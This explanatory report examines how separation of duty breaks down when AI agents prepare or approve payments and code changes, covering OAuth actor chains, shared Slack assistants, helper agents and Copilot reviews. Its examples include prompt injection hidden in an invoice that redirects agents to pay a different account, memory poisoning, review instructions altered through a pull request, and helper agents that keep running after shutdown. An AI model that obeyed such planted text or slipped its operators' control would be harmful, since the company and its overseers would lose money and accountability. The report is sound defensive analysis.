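The outermost `act` claim identifies the current actor, which is the agent making the request. The `act` claims nested inside it identify earlier actors, with the earliest one deepest. The standard treats these earlier actors as "informational only", so the payment system may consider only the top-level claims and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request.

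Alice is the token's subject, a top-level claim, so the payment system may still compare her with the preparer and refuse the approval. It is not allowed to base a refusal on finance-agent-3, even though the token names that agent.

This matters when the earlier agent's operator is also involved in the payment. Suppose Olga prepared the payment by hand, and Alice then asked finance-agent-3 to get it approved. Olga runs finance-agent-3 and can steer individual payments. Another team runs approval-agent-7, which approves whatever finance-agent-3 sends it. Olga could control both the preparation and the approval, so the combined rule should refuse the approval. But if the payment system relies on the token, it may check only Alice and approval-agent-7, and the payment goes out because neither of them leads to Olga.

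Alice remains visible only if every token exchange keeps her as the subject. If finance-agent-3 calls approval-agent-7 with its own credential, her name disappears from that point on. RFC 8693 also gives the recipient no general way to verify that the person behind a delegation chain has stayed the same throughout, according to *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, a problem statement by Reece (2026).

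### What the 2026 drafts would add

Several Internet-Drafts from 2026 would fill some of these gaps. Internet-Drafts are working documents posted with the IETF, the body that publishes the OAuth standards. A draft lasts at most six months unless its authors post a new version, and the IETF asks people to cite it only as work in progress. McGuinness's actor profile was due to expire on November 1, 2026. A draft on actor chains expires on December 17, and one on delegation chains expires on December 8. None of these drafts is a standard, so a company cannot assume that the products it buys will support them.

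The actor profile mainly makes the existing claims more precise. McGuinness requires each actor's entry to state the system in which its name is valid, so that two agents called finance-agent-3 in different systems aren't mistaken for one. The authorization server must not drop earlier actors to shorten a chain. A recommended label classifies each actor, for example as a service or an AI agent. The payment system could use this label to refuse approvals from agents. The draft includes a sample error message for a similar refusal, where a server rejects an actor because its type isn't allowed to create payments.

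The profile leaves open how to use the earlier actors, and McGuinness lets each company decide their role in access decisions. A server that passes these actors on may not have verified them.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) would let recipients use the whole chain. It defines six profiles, which combine three levels of disclosure with two kinds of evidence. At the fullest level, the recipient sees every actor and may base its decision on all of them. The payment system could then look up who operates finance-agent-3 and refuse the approval because of Olga.

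The draft's example of full disclosure is an emergency software fix. An on-call engineer starts the change, an incident commander approves it, and a security approver signs off. The systems that install the fix can check that all three took part. This is close to separation of duty, but the draft leaves business rules to each company, so it doesn't require a different person in each role.

Prasad and colleagues' payment example uses the lowest level of disclosure. A bank sends a wire payment through separate services for initiation, sanctions screening, fraud scoring, limit checks and release, and each service sees only the one before it. This hides the bank's internal controls from services that don't need to know about them, but the release service can't tell from its token who acted first. They note that this level is not enough for decisions that depend on the whole path. The authorization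 server can keep a fuller record, but the release service would need a way other than its token to consult it.

Privacy protections can also make it harder to tell whether the same person is behind two actions. This draft allows the subject to be an alias valid only within one workflow. If the company ran preparation and approval as separate workflows, Alice could appear under two aliases, and the payment system would treat her as two people. The company would need to use one alias across both workflows or have the authorization server match the two aliases.

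The third proposal records what each agent was allowed to do. According to *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), the `act` claim identifies the agents but not the limits set at each handover. Their draft adds a signed record of each handover, listing the two parties, the time, the limits and, in their example, a short description of the task. The records lead back to the person who gave the original authorization.

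In that example, one agent lets another check the stock of a single item, number 123. A company could use a similar record to show that Alice authorized her agent to prepare only one particular payment. This would help an auditor more than a `scope` that covers payments in general. The agent that hands over the work can also sign the record, so that neither that agent nor the server can invent or deny the handover on its own.

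Liu and colleagues also let the server pause a handover to ask the user for consent, for example when an agent is new or the operation is risky. If the agent is working for Alice, the server asks Alice, so this doesn't supply a second person any more than Auth0's approval step does. (A signed approval from someone else is a separate mechanism.)

None of the three drafts would put Olga in the chain, because she only configured the agent. The chain lists an agent only if it acted or another agent handed it work. Even if the chain is complete and signed, the company needs its own list of who operates each agent and who can steer it.

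### Can the chain itself be wrong?

The signature on a token shows that the authorization server issued it, but not that every handover listed in it took place. RFC 8693 doesn't require the server to check that the subject token and the actor token belong to the same piece of work. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, posted to the IETF's OAuth mailing list in February 2026, argues that a dishonest or compromised agent could exploit this to get a properly signed token describing a delegation chain that never existed.

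In the write-up's example, the subject is correct, but the current actor is an agent that was never authorized to work for that person. If this happened with the payment, comparing Alice's name with the preparer's would still work. But the company would look up the operator of the wrong agent, so it might miss Olga or block someone who had nothing to do with the payment.

According to the write-up, anything a system can log will end up in audits, where a false entry can put the blame on the wrong party. This risk remains even though recipients following the standard would not rely on earlier actors. The write-up recommends that companies keep a separate ledger of delegations on the server and check each chain against it. Servers can also use `may_act`, an optional claim identifying who may act for the subject. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't eliminate it, because the permitted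 agent may be compromised.

Others on the list took the problem seriously but disagreed about the remedy. Chiradeep (2026) had raised the issue, and Ayesha Dissanayaka, who was working on a related draft, replied that she agreed there was a gap. But she doubted that a token could list every permitted agent in advance, because an agent may only discover which helpers it needs during the task. Jeff Lombardo of AWS argued that each authorization server should decide for itself which exchanges are too risky. Lombardo also wanted a standard chain of actors, but in a separate document, because a chain discloses past interactions and not every company needs one.

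The evidence for the problem comes from reading the standard, not from a known attack. The main precedent was a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's identity system. Lombardo objected that this vulnerability came from unsigned tokens and a failure to check which customer a token belonged to. Chiradeep conceded that the connection was weaker than first presented, but still argued that developers would not look for the problem unless the specification mentioned it.

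Two companion drafts to the actor profile would make a false chain easier to detect. McGuinness's *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (2026) has each agent sign its own part in the chain, and *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) adds signed records of which server added each agent. The actor-chain draft has a similar option. These signatures could show that finance-agent-3 took part, but they could not show that Alice asked it to or that Olga could steer it.

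### Agents in a logged-in browser

This assumes that the agent has its own connection to the payment system. Some agents instead work inside a person's browser, reading pages and clicking buttons. If Alice has already logged in to the payment system, the browser sends her session credential with every click, whether she or the agent made it. No token exchange takes place, so there is no `act` claim for the agent.

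RFC 8693 doesn't discuss a browser agent acting in Alice's session, but the result fits its definition of impersonation. The payment system can't distinguish the agent from Alice. If she prepared the payment and the agent then clicks "approve" in the same session, both steps carry her name and the enforcement point rejects the approval. In this respect, a browser agent is safer than an agent with its own credential.

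When the agent works in Bob's browser and approves Alice's payment without him, as in pattern 6, the history looks exactly as it would if Bob had clicked the button himself. The payment system has no record that an agent is involved, so it can't apply a stricter rule to agents or look up the agent's operator. The drafts on actor chains don't help, because they change what goes into tokens, and here the system receives only an ordinary login session.

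A browser agent may also have access to more than one login. If Alice's old approver account is still open in another window, the agent could prepare the payment in one window and approve it in the other. This is the familiar problem of one person with two accounts, except that Alice might not notice the agent switching between them.

If the agent keeps its own log, the company might be able to use it to identify the agent's clicks. Someone would have to collect the log and match it to the payment, which may be impossible if an employee installed the agent privately. It is more dependable to give agents a separate connection that uses delegation tokens, and to make human approval require something a browser agent cannot supply. Telling employees not to use agents on the approval page is weaker, because the payment system can't distinguish an agent's click from a person's.

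### What the history has to store at each step

A history-based rule needs this information before anyone investigates a fraud. Suppose finance-agent-3 uses its own credential to prepare the payment for Alice, as in pattern 2, and the history stores only the agent's name. When Alice approves the payment, the enforcement point has no person's name to compare with hers, even if her own token is accurate.

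The payment system should therefore store the following for every attempted step. The example is the preparation Alice requested, but with a delegation token.

| What to store | Example | Why it may be lost later |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction, step and decision | Payment 4711, prepare, permitted | A token for preparing payments need not identify the payment |
| Details of the payment at that moment | Supplier, bank details, $48,000 | Someone may change them afterward |
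| Subject, under one identifier used everywhere | Alice | The token expires, and its subject may have been an alias |
| Person who made the request | Alice | The token has no field for this if it differs from the subject |
| Agent that acted, and the system that named it | finance-agent-3, company directory | An impersonation token or browser session leaves it out |
| Earlier agents in the chain | None | A later token may not list them |
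| People who could steer each agent, and its configuration version | Olga, version 12 | Staff and settings change |
| References to the token used and any token exchanged for it | Two token numbers | The exchange does not keep the two linked |
| Time and order of the event | 10:42:07, event 1 | Clocks in separate systems may disagree |

The formal check uses the names of the subject, the requester and the people who could steer the agent. If the company doesn't know who made the request, it should record the requester as unknown rather than enter the agent's name. The enforcement point can then hold the payment until someone identifies the requester, instead of treating the agent as a second person.

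Some of this information exists only briefly. Prasad and colleagues recommend that tokens under their profiles last between one and ten minutes. Even if the company keeps an expired token, it may not be able to trace the token's origin. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that does not tightly link the input and output tokens. If the authorization server did not record which token it exchanged for which, the company may not be able to identify the missing step from the final token.

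The server's records can help fill in only part of the table. For the signed versions of their chains, Prasad and colleagues expect the server to keep references to the old and new tokens, the agent's identity and signed proof, the intended recipient and the times. They also want these records to last long enough for auditors to check old signatures after the server has changed its keys. The list doesn't include the payment's bank details or the person who could steer the agent.

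Matching times across logs is a poor substitute for recording who made the request. Suppose Alice and Bob both send finance-agent-3 a task at 10:41, and it prepares the payment at 10:42 under its own credential. Either of them could have requested the payment. An auditor might be able to tell who did from the agent's conversation log, but only if the log still exists and links the conversation to this payment. A current list of operators may not show Olga's role either, because a colleague may have taken over the agent since then.

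Recovering the names is harder still when another company hosts the agent. The host may know who made the request, while the payment system records only which payment went through. Reece notes that no single organization then sees the whole chain, and calls for tamper-evident records that auditors can combine. For this to work, both companies' records would have to include the payment number. If the host logs only "request from customer" and deletes its conversations after 30 days, an auditor who asks in the second month will find the agent's name but won't be able to trace it to Alice.

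## Whose step is it when no single person directs the agent?

Even a complete record may not show whose step it was if no one person asked for it. An agent may start on a schedule, take requests from a whole team or follow a line of text in a supplier's invoice. The company should attribute each request separately, instead of permanently assigning each agent to one person, and hold the payment when it can't name anyone. If each agent has a named sponsor, the company can ask that person about the agent's steps, but sponsoring the agent doesn't make them count as one of the people that separation of duty requires.

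### An agent that starts on a schedule

Suppose finance-agent-3 opens the invoice inbox at seven every morning and prepares a payment for each new invoice. One morning it prepares the $48,000 payment. That step could be attributed to whoever created the schedule, anyone who has edited it, Olga as the operator, or whoever put the invoice in the inbox.

Products differ in whose accounts or credentials the agent uses. A scheduled task in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, belongs to one person's account, and Anthropic says that what it does through that person's connected accounts "appears as you". In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, event triggers originally used only the credentials of the agent's author. A Microsoft notice on itelio's website announced that a preview of triggers that run with the end user's credentials would start on July 30, 2026. Claude Tag, an Anthropic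 assistant that teams share in the chat program Slack, runs scheduled jobs in team channels under its own accounts.

Attributing a scheduled job's actions to its creator by default can go wrong in two ways. If Bob created the schedule, every payment it prepares counts as his, so he can't approve any of them, even though he hasn't seen the invoices. The more dangerous error is that someone else could change the job and then approve the result. In Claude Tag, anyone in the channel can edit its scheduled jobs. If the payment job allowed this, Alice could add a line about a supplier she invented, then approve the payment while covering for Bob, because the preparation would still count as his.

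The combined rule counts everyone who could have steered the payment. If everyone in the finance channel can edit the job, they all count, and none of them can approve the payment. The company therefore has to limit who can edit the schedule, or require a colleague to approve each edit. An employee who starts the agent by forwarding an invoice counts as the person who made the request.

Suppose the company has done this, nobody can steer individual payments alone, and the supplier emailed the invoice directly to the inbox. Then no employee is on the list for the preparation, so the system should hold the payment as a draft. Alice can open it, check the invoice and take over the preparation as her own, much as Sandhu's clerk took over a voucher after lunch. Bob can then approve it. This gives up some of the time the agent saved.

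### Does a sponsor count as the actor?

A company might be tempted to fill the empty list with the name of the agent's sponsor. In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's identity system for agents, a sponsor is accountable for an agent's purpose but, unlike an owner, can't reconfigure it. Microsoft describes owners as technical administrators and sponsors as business representatives, who decide such things as whether the company still needs the agent. (A third role, the manager, can request access for an agent's user account but can't modify or delete the agent.)

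These definitions don't make the sponsor the actor. In Entra's audit logs, the fields for who initiated and who performed an operation can contain the agent's identity or its user account. Microsoft's description of the logs lists no sponsor field. Microsoft recommends that each agent identity have a designated party ["accountable for the agent's actions"], but someone can be accountable for an action without taking it or knowing about it.

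A sponsor's powers also fit this reading. Sponsors can disable or delete an agent, change its list of sponsors and request access on its behalf. Others can reverse the deletion. Microsoft corrected its documentation in September 2026 to state that sponsors can't re-enable an agent. A sponsor can therefore stop the agent from paying anyone, but the role alone doesn't let them choose whom it pays.

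Sponsors may also know little about a particular payment. If an employee creates an agent identity through an application and names no sponsor, Entra usually makes that employee the sponsor. A group can also be a sponsor, which gives all its members a sponsor's rights, and one agent identity can have up to 100 sponsors. Counting all of them could block many honest approvals, while counting just one could list someone who never saw the invoice.

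The payment system should instead count people by what they can do. If Olga is both sponsor and owner, she counts when her powers as owner let her influence payments. The list of owners may leave out others who can do so, because Entra controls the agent's identity, while someone else may write its instructions in another product. When the system holds a payment, the sponsor can still help by finding out who requested it or asking a colleague to take over the preparation. Microsoft gives sponsors a similar job in security incidents, when they may have to judge whether an agent's behavior was expected.

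### When the owner changes between two steps

Suppose Olga owns finance-agent-3 and can steer it when it prepares the payment on Monday. On Tuesday she hands the agent to a colleague, Omar. On Wednesday she covers for Bob and approves the payment by hand. If the payment system looks up the agent's current owner, it attributes the preparation to Omar and accepts Olga's approval. It also bars Omar from approving a payment that he could not have influenced.

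The system avoids both errors if it uses the names stored with Monday's step instead of looking up the current owner.

After the handover, Omar can steer the payments that the agent prepares, but the agent still follows instructions that Olga wrote, and she may have kept a copy of its credentials. Both of them should count as preparing those payments until someone has reviewed the instructions and replaced the credentials. Otherwise, Olga could add an instruction about her supplier before giving the agent away, and the resulting payments would be attributed only to Omar.

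Sponsors can change without anyone choosing a replacement. When a sponsor leaves the organization, Entra transfers the sponsorship to their manager. Companies can set up automatic emails that notify managers and other sponsors of such changes. Microsoft warns that without these emails, the transfer happens silently and the agent keeps its permissions. Entra Diff's *Agent Default Inactivity Policy* describes a preview feature that lets companies require a minimum number of sponsors and periodic reconfirmation, which could help keep the list current.

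These transfers are another reason not to count sponsors as actors. Suppose Alice sponsors the preparing agent and reports to Bob. If she leaves, Bob becomes its sponsor, and a system that looked up current sponsors would treat him as the preparer of every payment waiting for his approval. Sponsors can also edit the list, so Alice could get around the check by replacing her name with a colleague's just before approving a payment from her own agent.

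### Several people in one thread

Anthropic designed Claude Tag for several people to direct one agent. *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) argues that there is no one person the agent should always act as, so in shared channels it normally works under accounts that an administrator sets up for it. What the agent can do depends on the channel, not on who asks, so an employee who can't open a code repository can have the agent read it if the channel has access.

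This makes permissions predictable, but according to Zenity, a security vendor, connected systems show only "Claude", while Anthropic's own log links each task to a requester. A payment system that compared account names would be applying the agent rule. Anthropic's documentation describes a partial remedy for software changes, which link back to the Slack thread they came from. A payment could carry a similar link and the requester's name.

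The requester may not be the only person who matters. Suppose four employees are in the channel when the agent prepares the $48,000 payment:

| Person | What they did in the thread | Counts for the preparation? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Asked the agent to pay the supplier | Yes |
| Carol | Posted the account number that the agent copied into the payment | Yes |
| Bob | Remarked that the supplier looked fine | No, if the agent's work did not depend on it |
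| Dana | Read the messages | No |

If the system counts only the person who started the thread, it misses Carol, who could have posted her own account number. If it counts the last person to post, it may pick Bob, who then can't approve. Counting everyone in the channel would bar Bob and Dana from approving for no good reason. The company should therefore attribute each request to the person who made it and add anyone whose message directly supplied the payee, the account or the amount. It could leave Carol out if Alice had to confirm the account number against an independent record before the agent used it.

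Bob's remark shouldn't count as an approval either. He may have made it before the agent filled in the account number.

Claude Tag already attributes some work per request. If a task needs something that only Alice's accounts can reach, the assistant asks her first, works with her permissions and records the work under her name. Other people's requests in the thread still run with the channel's access. Anthropic designed the assistant to treat their posts as information for Alice's task, not as instructions, which should make it harder for Carol to direct work done with Alice's permissions. But Carol could still influence who gets paid by posting an account number, because that is information the task might use.

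Anthropic also plans an optional check that would let the assistant act only if both the channel and the requesting user have permission. This would stop Alice from using the channel's approval rights when she has none herself. Like Hardy's repairs, it would not stop her from approving her own payment while she covers for Bob.

The company should take each speaker's name from Slack's record of which account posted each message. As with the shared agent in pattern 4, it shouldn't rely on the language model to work out who said what. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were built for one user but involve other people. It notes that the standard format for feeding a conversation to a model typically puts all human input under a single "user" role. In the studies, assistants confused speakers, followed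 instructions from people with less authority over those from people with more, and accepted superficial signs of identity as proof that someone was the owner.

When even that record leaves doubt, Chen and colleagues recommend preserving the uncertainty instead of merging everyone into one user, which fits the cautious practice of listing everyone who might count. They also warn that such records store more information about employees and that repeated checks can interrupt their work.

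### Agents that start other agents

Suppose Alice asks finance-agent-3 to pay the supplier, and the agent starts one helper to read the invoice and another to enter the payment. The payment step could belong to Alice or to anyone who can steer any of the three agents. If the system treats the second helper's caller as the invoking user, the result is finance-agent-3, which isn't a person. The helpers may also lack separate names. In Foundry, another Microsoft platform for building agents, agents in a project share one identity until someone publishes them.

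As in the proposed extension of the policy algebra, the helper should inherit the people attached to the request that started it, plus anyone who can steer the helper. The names have to stay with the request, not with the helper. Otherwise, a permanent helper that serves the whole company would gradually collect every employee's name, and nobody could approve its work. The same rule should apply to an agent that schedules its own later tasks. If finance-agent-3 fails to prepare Alice's payment on Tuesday and schedules another attempt for Friday, that attempt still counts as Alice's.

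Inheritance needs a limit when the original request ends. Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which someone terminates a supervising agent but the agents it started keep running, with no one seeing or governing them. Suppose Alice realizes at noon that the invoice is forged and shuts down finance-agent-3, but the helper it started still enters the payment ten minutes later.

Treating the helper's step as something Alice wanted would be unfair, but deleting her name would let her approve the payment as if she had never been involved. The system should keep her name to compare with the approver's and refuse the helper's step, because the permission that came from her request has ended. To know when to refuse, it needs a reference to the original request and a way to check whether Alice has canceled it. Checking only when the helper starts isn't enough, because withdrawing a permission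 during a long task has to interrupt the agents already at work, as Reid and colleagues note.

They also recommend that shutting down a supervising agent shut down its helpers, and that agents have time limits so that any left running eventually stop. Here, a time limit alone would have helped only if it was under ten minutes. They also want each running copy to have its own identifier, so that investigators can tell which of several identical helpers entered the payment.

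### Text from outside the company

An agent can also take directions from someone who has no user account. Suppose the supplier's invoice contains an instruction, invisible to human readers, for any AI agent to use a different bank account and approve the payment. Alice's agent follows it when preparing the payment, and Bob's agent follows it when approving the payment. These steps could be attributed to Alice, Bob, the operators of the two agents, or whoever wrote the instruction.

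If the system attributes the steps to Alice and Bob by default, it finds two different employees and releases the money, although an outsider determined both steps. The combined rule can prevent this if the company also applies it to outsiders. Anyone whose text an agent might follow could determine that agent's step, so the invoice's author belongs on both lists. The lists then overlap, and the system refuses the approval. This check doesn't require the author's real name, only evidence that both agents read the same outside document. If Bob examines the payment and approves it himself, the author is not on the list for the approval and the payment can go out.

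At least one person on each list should be an employee. Otherwise, a supplier could start the preparing agent by email and count as the preparer. The company should hold the payment if any list has no employee.

To apply this rule, the system has to know where text came from. Reid and colleagues describe taint tracing, which labels data with its origin and carries the label through every later stage. The label has to survive in the agent's memory too. The review by Chen and colleagues reports that people other than an agent's owner could plant text in its memory that redirected its later actions. An invoice from March might then influence a payment in June, even if the agent never reopened it.

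Outside text can also look like a message from a colleague. An email signed "Bob" counts as a request from Bob only if it came through a channel that verifies his identity. According to the review's safety tests, even genuine messages from coworkers can lead an agent away from what its user wanted, so the system should also label internal text with its author.

None of this is well tested yet. The review identified 118 distinct risks across its 58 studies, and researchers had implemented or tested a response to only 32. These figures don't measure how often such failures happen at work. But in one of the studies, an invalid approval led to a booking, and the reviewers found no demonstrated method that reliably keeps invalid approvals from taking effect. The payment system should therefore check the names itself rather than accept an agent's report that someone has approved.

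## What do code-review systems do when a developer's own agent wrote the code?

GitHub, a website where developers store and review code, treats code written by its Copilot agent as the work of the person who requested it, so that person's approval doesn't count toward the number of approvals a change needs. This is a practical use of the user rule, and it prevents simple self-approval. But a second developer may be able to direct the agent and then approve the result, the rule may not cover other vendors' agents, and administrators can now let Copilot itself supply an approval.

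A pull request is a proposal to change a project's shared code. Colleagues can examine it before anyone merges it, which puts the changes into effect. A project can require a certain number of approvals from people other than the author before anyone can merge a pull request.

The payment system is software too, so a change to its code can remove the need for a second person's approval. Suppose payments above $10,000 need Bob's approval, and Olga asks Copilot to change the code so that only payments above $50,000 do. If she could approve that change alone, the $48,000 payment would go out without Bob's approval, and the payment log would show nothing wrong. Her colleague Omar, who also works on the code, should have to approve the change first.

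### Copilot's code counts as its requester's

In mid-2025, a developer could give Copilot a task by assigning it an issue, GitHub's term for a description of a bug or a wanted feature. The agent wrote the code, opened a pull request and asked the developer to review it. According to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, if the project required approvals, the developer who had assigned the issue could not approve the pull request, so someone else had to.

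By spring 2026, GitHub let the requester approve but didn't count that approval toward the required number. The new wording also covered anyone who asked Copilot to create a pull request, not only people who assigned it an issue. The rule was much the same in September 2026. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells developers that their approval won't count and that "another reviewer must approve". GitHub's list of the agent's risks and Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* still say the requester can't approve at all, but Olga needs Omar's approval under either version.

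GitHub can refuse to count Olga's approval because it runs the agent and has a record of who gave it the task. It lists Copilot as the author of the agent's changes and the requester as co-author, so a check that compared only the author with the approver would count her approval, as in pattern 2. GitHub's record keeps both names, as a record of delegated work should, and links each change to a log of the agent's session.

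The rule has no effect in a project that requires no approvals. There, Olga could merge Copilot's change without asking anyone.

### A second developer who steers the agent

Once Copilot has opened the pull request, Olga and anyone else with write access (permission to change the project's code) can request further changes by mentioning Copilot in a comment. By default, Copilot adds these changes directly to the pull request. Since August 2025, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent*, it has ignored comments that don't mention it, so colleagues can discuss the code without changing it by accident.

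Suppose Olga asks Copilot only for a clearer payment form. Omar comments that Copilot should also raise the limit to $50,000, the agent does so, and Omar approves the pull request. GitHub describes the bar on approving as applying to the user who asked the agent to create the pull request, in this case Olga. It is unclear whether Omar's later instruction disqualifies him too, because the September wording, under which "your approval of a Copilot pull request" doesn't count, could be read either way. If his approval counts, he has approved a change he requested himself, possibly without Olga ever seeing it.

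The same thing could happen if Olga wrote the payment form by hand. When Omar mentions Copilot on her pull request, the agent gets write access to the branch that holds her changes.

GitHub already records most of the information it would need to close this gap. It lists the developer who requested a change as a co-author, so it should list Omar as a co-author of the new limit. GitHub could refuse to count approvals from anyone listed this way. Neither Olga's nor Omar's approval would then count, and a third developer would have to approve.

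A team of two has no third developer, so it could instead treat each change as a separate step, with Omar approving what Olga requested and Olga approving what Omar requested. Two people would then have judged every change in the pull request. GitHub's current rule doesn't allow this, because Olga's approval never counts. For now, Omar can ask Copilot to put the new limit in a separate pull request, which makes him its requester and means someone else has to approve it. This is a good habit for an honest team, but it won't stop a developer who wants to avoid review.

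### Agents that GitHub does not run

The rule GitHub describes is about Copilot, but other vendors' agents can open pull requests under an app identity, an account that belongs to the software. If Olga gives one of these agents a task in a chat program or on the vendor's website, the pull request lists the app as its author, and GitHub may have no record of her request. Her approval then looks like an independent review. A company that uses such agents should test whether its projects count that approval.

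GitHub has also run into the missing name in billing. When a bot opens a pull request and a project's settings automatically request a Copilot review, GitHub notes that there is no licensed account "to attribute the review to", so it charges the organization if the organization allows this. This works for billing because any party can pay, but separation of duty needs the name of a person.

If the requester's name is missing, the company can require one more approval. Suppose a project needs two approvals for any pull request from an app. Olga may give one without anyone noticing that she requested the change, but someone else has to give the other. This assumes that both approvals come from people.

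Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a check that companies can add to GitHub, could help set this up. Its policy file sets how many people must approve a change to a given part of the project and where Claude may approve changes. The company could require two people for the folder that holds the payment code. That rule would also apply to code that people write by hand, so Olga's own work there would need two reviewers besides her.

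Agents that run on a developer's computer raise the opposite problem. GitHub's Copilot CLI, for example, can edit files and run commands after asking for permission. If a local agent submits code under Olga's name, GitHub treats the pull request as hers and doesn't let her approve it. As with the browser agent in Alice's session, this blocks self-approval but leaves no record that an agent was involved.

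### When Copilot also approves

Copilot can review code as well as write it, and since September 2026 its review can count as a required approval. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, the feature is a preview and off by default. Administrators can control it for a whole enterprise, an organization or a single project, and limit it to certain files. If someone adds changes after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval, as it does with a human reviewer's.

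Copilot's coding agent can't approve or merge a pull request, but Copilot's code review is a separate function, which GitHub has extended to fully review the agent's pull requests. Once administrators allow Copilot's code review to approve pull requests, its approval counts "the same way a teammate's approval would." GitHub's instructions for approvals make no exception for code that Copilot wrote.

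A change can therefore go through without a second person reviewing it. Suppose a project requires *n* approvals and Olga asked Copilot for the change. Her own approval doesn't count, so *n* other people have to approve it, or *n* − 1 if Copilot approves it too. If the project requires two approvals, Omar or another colleague still has to review the change, but if it requires only one, nobody besides Olga has to.

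In that case Copilot writes the new limit, Copilot approves it and Olga merges it. GitHub requires a human to review and merge the agent's pull requests, but that human can apparently be the requester, and merging the change doesn't show that she read it. So no more than one person has to see the change before it is merged. Even if Olga read the code and approved it, GitHub would ignore her approval and count Copilot's, although Copilot wrote the code.

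A company that turns on Copilot's approvals can keep a second person in the process by raising the number of required approvals from one to two. If Copilot declines to approve, two colleagues have to approve the change instead, which is slower but safe.

GitHub requires a human to merge code written by its own agent, but that restriction doesn't cover other vendors' bots. If a company lets one of those bots merge its own pull requests, and Copilot supplies the only required approval, the code can change without any person having seen it.

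Even if an AI reviewer can count as a second party, Copilot's approval of its own code probably adds less than a first review by someone new. By default, GitHub has the agent request a review from Copilot code review before it finishes, and the agent tries to fix the problems found. A later approval may therefore come from a reviewer whose objections the agent has already addressed.

Olga may also be able to influence the reviewer. GitHub has Copilot read a project's review instructions from the branch under review, so developers can test new instructions before merging them. Olga's pull request could add a line to those instructions telling reviewers to treat changes to approval limits as routine. If Copilot followed it, she would have determined the approval as well as the change, and the combined rule would put her on both lists. Anthropic's tool reads its policy from the project's default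 branch instead, so a pull request can't relax the policy that applies to it.

Administrators can reduce this risk by using the limit on files to exclude the payment code and every file from which Copilot takes review instructions. There may be several instruction files, because the reviewer also reads those meant for other companies' agents, such as CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md.

### SLSA requires two people

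SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for protecting software from tampering. Its *Source* requirements have four levels, and the highest requires two-party review, meaning that at least two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch. A trusted person is a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes, so an agent such as Copilot can't be one of the two.

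SLSA requires that a change be either uploaded by one person and reviewed by another, or reviewed by two different people. It also requires approval of the final version, including anything added during the review. The table compares these requirements with GitHub's rule for a project that needs one approval. In each row, Olga has asked Copilot for the change.

| Who approves the final version | GitHub, one required approval | SLSA, highest level |
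|---|---|---|
| Olga | Not enough | Not enough |
| Omar | Enough | Enough if Olga counts as the uploader |
| Omar, after telling Copilot to add something | Apparently enough | Not enough |
| Olga and Omar | Enough | Enough |
| Copilot | Enough if administrators allow it | Not enough |

The second row depends on who counts as the uploader when an agent uploads a change at someone's request, which SLSA leaves open. If Olga is the uploader, she and Omar are an acceptable pair, but if Copilot is, two people have to review the change because Copilot is not a trusted person. Olga and Omar can avoid the question by both reviewing it. GitHub's switch to letting requesters approve helps because Olga's approval records her review, even though it doesn't count. But GitHub won't block the merge if she skips the review, and SLSA calls for the system to enforce the requirement.

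In the third row, only Omar has agreed to the part he added. SLSA's rule about the final version requires someone else to review that part too.

An approval is also valid only for one context, such as one branch of one project. If Omar approves the $50,000 limit for a test version of the payment system, Olga can't use his approval to put the limit into the live version.

SLSA does allow exceptions for a "trusted robot", a program that the organization authorizes to act in defined situations. The organization may, for example, let it merge changes without review by two people. One of SLSA's examples is Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside software a project relies on. To qualify, a robot must have an identity and a codebase that nobody can influence alone. An agent whose program Olga can rewrite without a colleague's agreement therefore isn't a trusted robot. This requirement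 resembles the test for whether she can steer an agent.

SLSA's definition mentions only the robot's identity and codebase. A company that wants to exempt an AI agent should also apply the test to the agent's instructions and the files it reads, because Olga could steer the agent through those too.

### The Linux kernel requires a human signature

Linux kernel developers send proposed changes, called patches, to maintainers, who decide whether to accept them. Each patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document forbids AI agents to add this line because only humans can legally make the certification. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it meets the license requirements, sign off and take full responsibility. When an assistant finds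 and fixes a bug, it must leave the result for a person to review and "must never send anything itself".

Like GitHub's rule, this one attributes the agent's work to its user. If Olga's agent wrote a kernel patch, her name would be on it, and she could not blame the agent for a mistake she should have found. Her signature would certify where the code came from and who answers for it, just as it would if she had typed every line. Separation of duty also requires a second person's judgment, which has to come from the maintainer. The guidance on AI has no separate rule for a maintainer whose own agent wrote the patch, so a project that copied only the sign-off rule would not have separation of duty.

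Until the autumn of 2026, contributors also had to disclose their use of AI in an "Assisted-by" line. The line originally named the tool and the model version, but by September the Linux kernel guidance called for only the word "LLM" and the names of any specialized analysis tools.

In July, Jeff Layton, a kernel developer, had proposed dropping the requirement, arguing that not everyone complied, that the line gave AI companies free advertising and that nobody was sure what the information was for. Replying on the kernel's mailing list, Pinchart (2026) noted that another kernel document still included a request for contributors to disclose such tools, and suggested keeping a reference to it in the guidance.

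The maintainers decided in October to drop the line, according to Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026). The section about it was gone from the guidance by November. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, according to a report by the news site LWN, quoted in LPAR's personal blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026). They want contributors to explain this in the cover letter, which introduces a set of patches, and not in the permanent description of the change. LPAR objects that when serious defects turn up, nobody will readily be able to tell whether a language model wrote the code.

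That may make it harder to study AI's effect on the kernel, but it has little effect on separation of duty, because the Assisted-by line named only a tool and the sign-off still names the person. The label would matter more to a company that wanted a stricter rule for agents' code, such as two reviewers instead of one. Layton's complaint about compliance suggests that such a company shouldn't rely on developers to label their own patches. GitHub can apply the label automatically when its cloud agent writes the code, but not when Olga's local agent submits code under her name. For changes submitted under a developer's name, the company would do better to require the same number of reviewers whether or not an agent helped.

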